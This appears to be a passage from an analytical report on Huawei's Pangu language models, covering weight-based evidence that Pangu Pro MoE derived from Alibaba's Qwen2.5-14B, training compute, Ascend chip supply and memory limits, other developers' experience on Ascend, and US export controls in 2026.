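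Zhang's results for models known to be related suggest that traces of Qwen could survive 13 trillion tokens of further training. Calculated from the p-values, the match between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba produced through heavy further training, is about 71% of the maximum. The match between Qwen1.5-MoE and the dense model that Alibaba upcycled to make it is about 63%. Pangu's 75% match is what one would expect from a descendant.

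Zhang lists the Pangu case under "Comprehensive Obfuscation" and describes the matching matrices as close to permutations, meaning they mostly pair positions one to one. If the positions are in a different order in the two models, as the heading implies, this would be hard to explain by training alone, which doesn't normally reorder them. Someone might have reordered the weights to disguise them, or for a technical reason.

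### A second test, and what remains uncertain

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Wuhan University, uses another method. It multiplies each layer's Q and K matrices together, and likewise V and O, then compares the products' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can alter Q and K in ways that cancel out and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but these changes also cancel out in the product.

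Wang and colleagues first tested the method on 55 pairs of models, some related and some not. It reached an F1 score, which penalises both missed relatives and false alarms, of 0.987. It also correctly linked a mixture-of-experts model to Llama 2, from which it had been built. When they compared Pangu Pro MoE with a range of open models, the closest were Qwen2.5-14B and a mathematics model fine-tuned from it. Similarity to Llama-2-13B was negligible, although it has the same hidden size and number of query heads as Pangu Pro MoE, so matching dimensions alone do not produce a high score. Wang and colleagues call the result a "potential lineage connection" and write that confirmation needs further evidence.

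These two results make the case against Huawei much stronger than HonestAGI's correlations did. Similar design or training data might explain similar curves, but they don't readily explain why thousands of arbitrary positions in the embeddings match. Distillation doesn't readily explain the match either. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that tests of weights can't detect distillation, because the new model takes none of the old one's weights. Reusing Alibaba's code would also not produce the match.

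At least part of Pangu Pro MoE most likely began as Qwen2.5-14B. Some doubt remains because the strongest result depends mainly on one researcher's method, and that researcher has become more cautious. Zhang and Goldstein's 2026 revision lists the model's origin as unclear. The tests also can't show how much of the model's ability came from Qwen, or who at Huawei knew about any reuse.

Huawei could do a lot to settle the question by publishing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the first days of training. The earliest checkpoints would match Qwen almost perfectly if the model started from Qwen, and would show no match if it started from random numbers.

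## How far the release shows independence from American chips

Huawei's open models often come up in arguments about whether American export controls work. Some people think Ascend chips can now both train and run a strong model, so the controls slow China less than Washington intended. He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, took this view after DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Ascend in April 2026, telling reporters, "Top Chinese AI models can now run on Chinese hardware" (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argues that the restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). Sales in that market would then pay for better Ascend chips.

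Sceptics reply that a chip maker tuning its own model on its own chips is the easiest case. Huawei employs the engineers who designed the hardware, and it can absorb costs that a customer would not. Its success doesn't show how many chips it can make or whether another company could repeat the work. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* the same month that its chips were still a generation behind American ones.

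The two sides are partly talking about different things. Training a model, making chips in volume, supporting outside developers and winning customers are separate problems, and Huawei has got much further with some than with others.

### Training a strong model

Later in 2025, Huawei also published the weights of its 718-billion-parameter model, which uses 39 billion parameters per token. This model is better evidence than Pangu Pro MoE that language models can be trained on Ascend chips. Its technical report, *Pangu Ultra MoE*, concludes that Ascend can handle every stage of training a leading language model.

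Huawei next released openPangu-R-72B-2512, which is close to Pangu Pro MoE in size but was trained on nearly twice as much data. Huawei reports that it scored 83.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 84.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 73.7 and 82.6 for the older model. It did less well on some tests of using software tools, scoring 49.4 on simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company.

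Huawei announced openPangu 2.0 at a developer conference in Shenzhen on 12 June 2026. The larger version, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them per token. Huawei published the model's weights and technical report that summer. According to Open Source For You, Huawei pre-trained it on about 34 trillion tokens using Ascend 910B chips, the generation before the 910C. The design uses ideas from other laboratories, including multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that saves memory by storing compressed keys and values.

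The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives a rough comparison of these training runs. The table includes Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, one of the large Chinese open models of 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 72 billion | 16 billion | 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 74 billion | 15 billion | 24 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
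| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 505 billion | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 27 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

Training openPangu-2.0-Pro took almost three times as much computation as training Pangu Pro MoE. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for the 2025 model, 10,000 processors would need about six weeks, so Huawei's account is again physically plausible. But Xiaomi's run took nearly twice as much computation as openPangu-2.0-Pro's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is larger still, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Quartz (2026). By these figures, which measure effort rather than quality, Huawei's best open model is smaller in scale than the largest Chinese models.

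At the June conference, Yu Chengdong, who leads Huawei's language-model work, said that much of the company's computing power goes to other Chinese firms, "leaving very limited resources for ourselves" (China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026)). Yu added that extremely large models need too much computing power, and that Huawei had chosen several hundred billion parameters for efficiency. The new model uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as the 718-billion-parameter model of 2025. So Huawei can train strong models on Ascend chips, but it doesn't have enough of its own chips to spare for the very largest.

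### What the Qwen dispute changes

Even if Pangu Pro MoE began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, as tests of its weights suggest, Ascend chips may still have run all 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reports. That run would test the cluster almost as well as training from scratch, because each token takes the same arithmetic whether the starting weights are random or come from another model, and engineers still have to keep thousands of processors busy and recover when some of them fail.

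If Huawei started from another developer's trained weights, its claim to have made the model without outside work would be false, and the benchmark scores would no longer show what training on Ascend had achieved. The borrowed part could be large. Alibaba reports that it trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 14-billion-parameter version, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than Huawei's entire run, and Alibaba presumably used Nvidia chips. Starting from trained weights also skips the early part of training, when a badly chosen set-up can make the process fail altogether.

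By late 2026, the answer to whether Ascend can train a strong model no longer depends much on Pangu Pro MoE. The later openPangu-R-72B-2512 has 50 layers where Qwen2.5-14B has 48, a hidden size of 4,608 instead of 5,120, and 64 attention heads instead of 40, so Huawei couldn't have copied Qwen's attention matrices into it without resizing them. This doesn't rule out other kinds of reuse. Huawei describes the model only as "trained on Ascend", whereas it describes its 7-billion-parameter models as trained from scratch. Researchers could settle much of this by running the same tests of descent on the later models, whose weights are public.

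The dispute does more harm to Huawei's credibility. The main evidence that each model in the series was trained on Ascend chips is Huawei's own statement. If Huawei gave a false account of where one model came from, readers have reason to want further evidence about the others.

### Who makes the chips, and how many

A model trained without Nvidia chips may still depend on manufacturing outside mainland China. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC took over production of Ascend processors. But in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die (the silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC. Huawei had apparently obtained such dies through intermediaries. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had produced more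 than two million of them. A 910C combines two dies, so that would be enough for about a million processors.

In October 2025, TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples of the 910C as well, along with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The United States had restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, so Huawei probably used older stock. Open Source For You also notes that training openPangu-2.0-Pro on the 910B doesn't establish a fully domestic supply chain. The same is true of Pangu Pro MoE, because nobody outside Huawei knows where the dies in its training cluster came from.

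Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary. Kessler's ceiling was 200,000 chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The estimates may differ on whether to count processors assembled from stockpiled TSMC dies. Either figure is compatible with the 300 or so large clusters that Huawei says it shipped in 2025, which would have contained about 115,000 processors at 384 each.

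Memory now looks like the tighter limit. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei has started shipping its own brand of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but hasn't named the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Open Source For You expects Huawei to rely on the Chinese memory maker CXMT in future.

The memory shortage has already raised prices. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its forthcoming Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) attributes the rise to the cost of HBM and reports similar increases at three Chinese rivals. Foundries also limit supply. Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* (2026) reports that Alibaba,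 Tencent and ByteDance rushed to order another new chip, the 950PR, while local factories struggled to supply it.

The sceptics have the better case on supply. Export controls have not stopped Huawei from designing usable processors, but limits on manufacturing and memory still restrict how many it can sell.

### Other developers' experience

DeepSeek's attempt is the best-known case of an outside company struggling to train a model on Ascend chips. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for the successor to its R1 model. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the problems delayed the model.

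The case for independence from American chips had strengthened by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, though accounts differ on how much. Baptista, writing for Reuters, reported that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Fortune (2026) went further, reporting that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train its new model. But Baptista reported that DeepSeek had not said whether it also used Nvidia chips to train V4, and Quartz described the split between Nvidia and Ascend chips as unknown. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced processors, despite the export controls.

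DeepSeek's technical report makes the narrower claim that its method of spreading experts across chips works on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware (EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026)). The South China Morning Post wrote that advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training, and that Huawei had adapted its servers to V4 for inference. He Hui's remark is consistent with this because it was about running models, not training them.

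A group that includes Huawei later did V4-Pro's post-training, the stage after pre-training, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* treats this as evidence that Chinese chips can handle training work. It is limited evidence, because post-training usually takes far less computation than pre-training and Huawei's own engineers took part.

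The state-owned operator China Telecom and the speech-technology company iFlytek both say they trained large language models on Ascend. In January 2026 the startup Zhipu said the same of its image model GLM-Image. None of the three has publicised difficulties like DeepSeek's. iFlytek and Zhipu are themselves on the US Entity List, so they had less choice of chips than most companies.

Published measurements are more useful than announcements here, and the most detailed come from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*. They moved several small training jobs from Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C. One came from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. These are the times on eight processors of each kind:

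| Set-up | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, with Nvidia's automatic optimisation | 128 seconds |
| H100, without it | 338 seconds |
| 910C, first working version | 563 seconds |
| 910C, tuned by a general coding agent | 419 seconds |
| 910C, tuned with TrainBridge | 283 seconds |

The first version on Ascend took 4.4 times as long as the H100 version. The 910C's lower peak speed, about 76% of the H100's, explains only a small part of this, since by itself it would make a job take about 1.3 times as long. Much of the rest comes from the H100's compiler, software that rewrites a program to suit the chip, for example by merging many small steps into one. With that compiler off, the Ascend version took about 1.7 times as long. Chen and colleagues could not get Ascend's equivalent compiler to produce a working version of the whole program.

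TrainBridge is an AI agent that studies what the Nvidia compiler changed and makes similar changes by hand in the Ascend program. It had 12 hours for this job. Across 27 versions of the contest program, with up to 18 hours for each, it cut the average gap from 4.0 times to 2.0 times. On four other jobs, including image classification, the gap fell from 2.8 to 1.5. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-SOL, an OpenAI model, so even this way of improving Ascend performance used American AI.

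These jobs used at most eight processors, so they are weak evidence about clusters of thousands, where failures and the connections between processors matter more. They do support the sceptics' point that Huawei's results on its own models don't carry over automatically. A newcomer to Ascend can expect to get a program running and then spend time making it fast.

Tuning the individual operations is also hard to automate. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tests how well AI agents can speed up existing Ascend kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as normalisation. On the first 17 tasks, about 70% of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. Some of those kernels may already have been close to their limit, so the agents didn't necessarily miss large gains.

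Running a finished model is easier than training one. *An Empirical Study of openPangu Quantization on Ascend NPUs* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Huawei's 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on the 910B. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, at some risk to accuracy. With 8-bit weights, the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as at full precision, scoring 68.2 on the general-knowledge test MMLU in both cases under the simplest method. With 4-bit weights, it scored between 62 and 65, depending on the method. The smaller model lost more accuracy, and its score on school mathematics fell from 30 to between 10 and 17. With 2-bit weights, both models scored close to chance.

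Shi and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing used standard quantisation methods and common PyTorch tools, one NPU at a time. Their study shows researchers outside Huawei doing routine deployment work on its chips. They measured accuracy but not speed, so the study doesn't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia.

Developers can also run openPangu without Ascend. *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, a conversion by a developer called mrexodia, lets the smaller openPangu 2.0 model, which has 92 billion parameters, run on Nvidia and Apple machines. It generates about 25 tokens per second on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop AI computer. The conversion needs a special version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and the conversion's page showed only 45 downloads in a month. Downloads of one volunteer's conversion are a poor measure of the model's popularity, but they don't suggest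 that foreign developers are rushing to adopt Huawei's software.

### Demand, and American chips in late 2026

Chinese demand for Ascend is growing. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and its rival Cambricon to dominate China's AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* predict that Chinese chips will take 90% of the domestic market. Huawei is also trying to make Ascend a safe choice for customers who use other companies' models. On 6 August 2026, it announced support for Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash on the day the model came out (Internet Info Agency's *Huawei Ascend Achieves Day-Zero Adaptation* (2026)).

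Market share is a poor guide to what developers prefer, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales in China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The United States began reviewing applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff. Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, then restricted imports.

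*After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department finalised a new AI export rule on 16 November 2026. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) describes tighter American restrictions on advanced chips and on access to computing power overseas. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

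Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Huawei reportedly planned to make about as many 910Cs in all of 2026, and the 910C is slower than the H200. Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR outperforms the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but still lags behind the H200, according to Index.vn.
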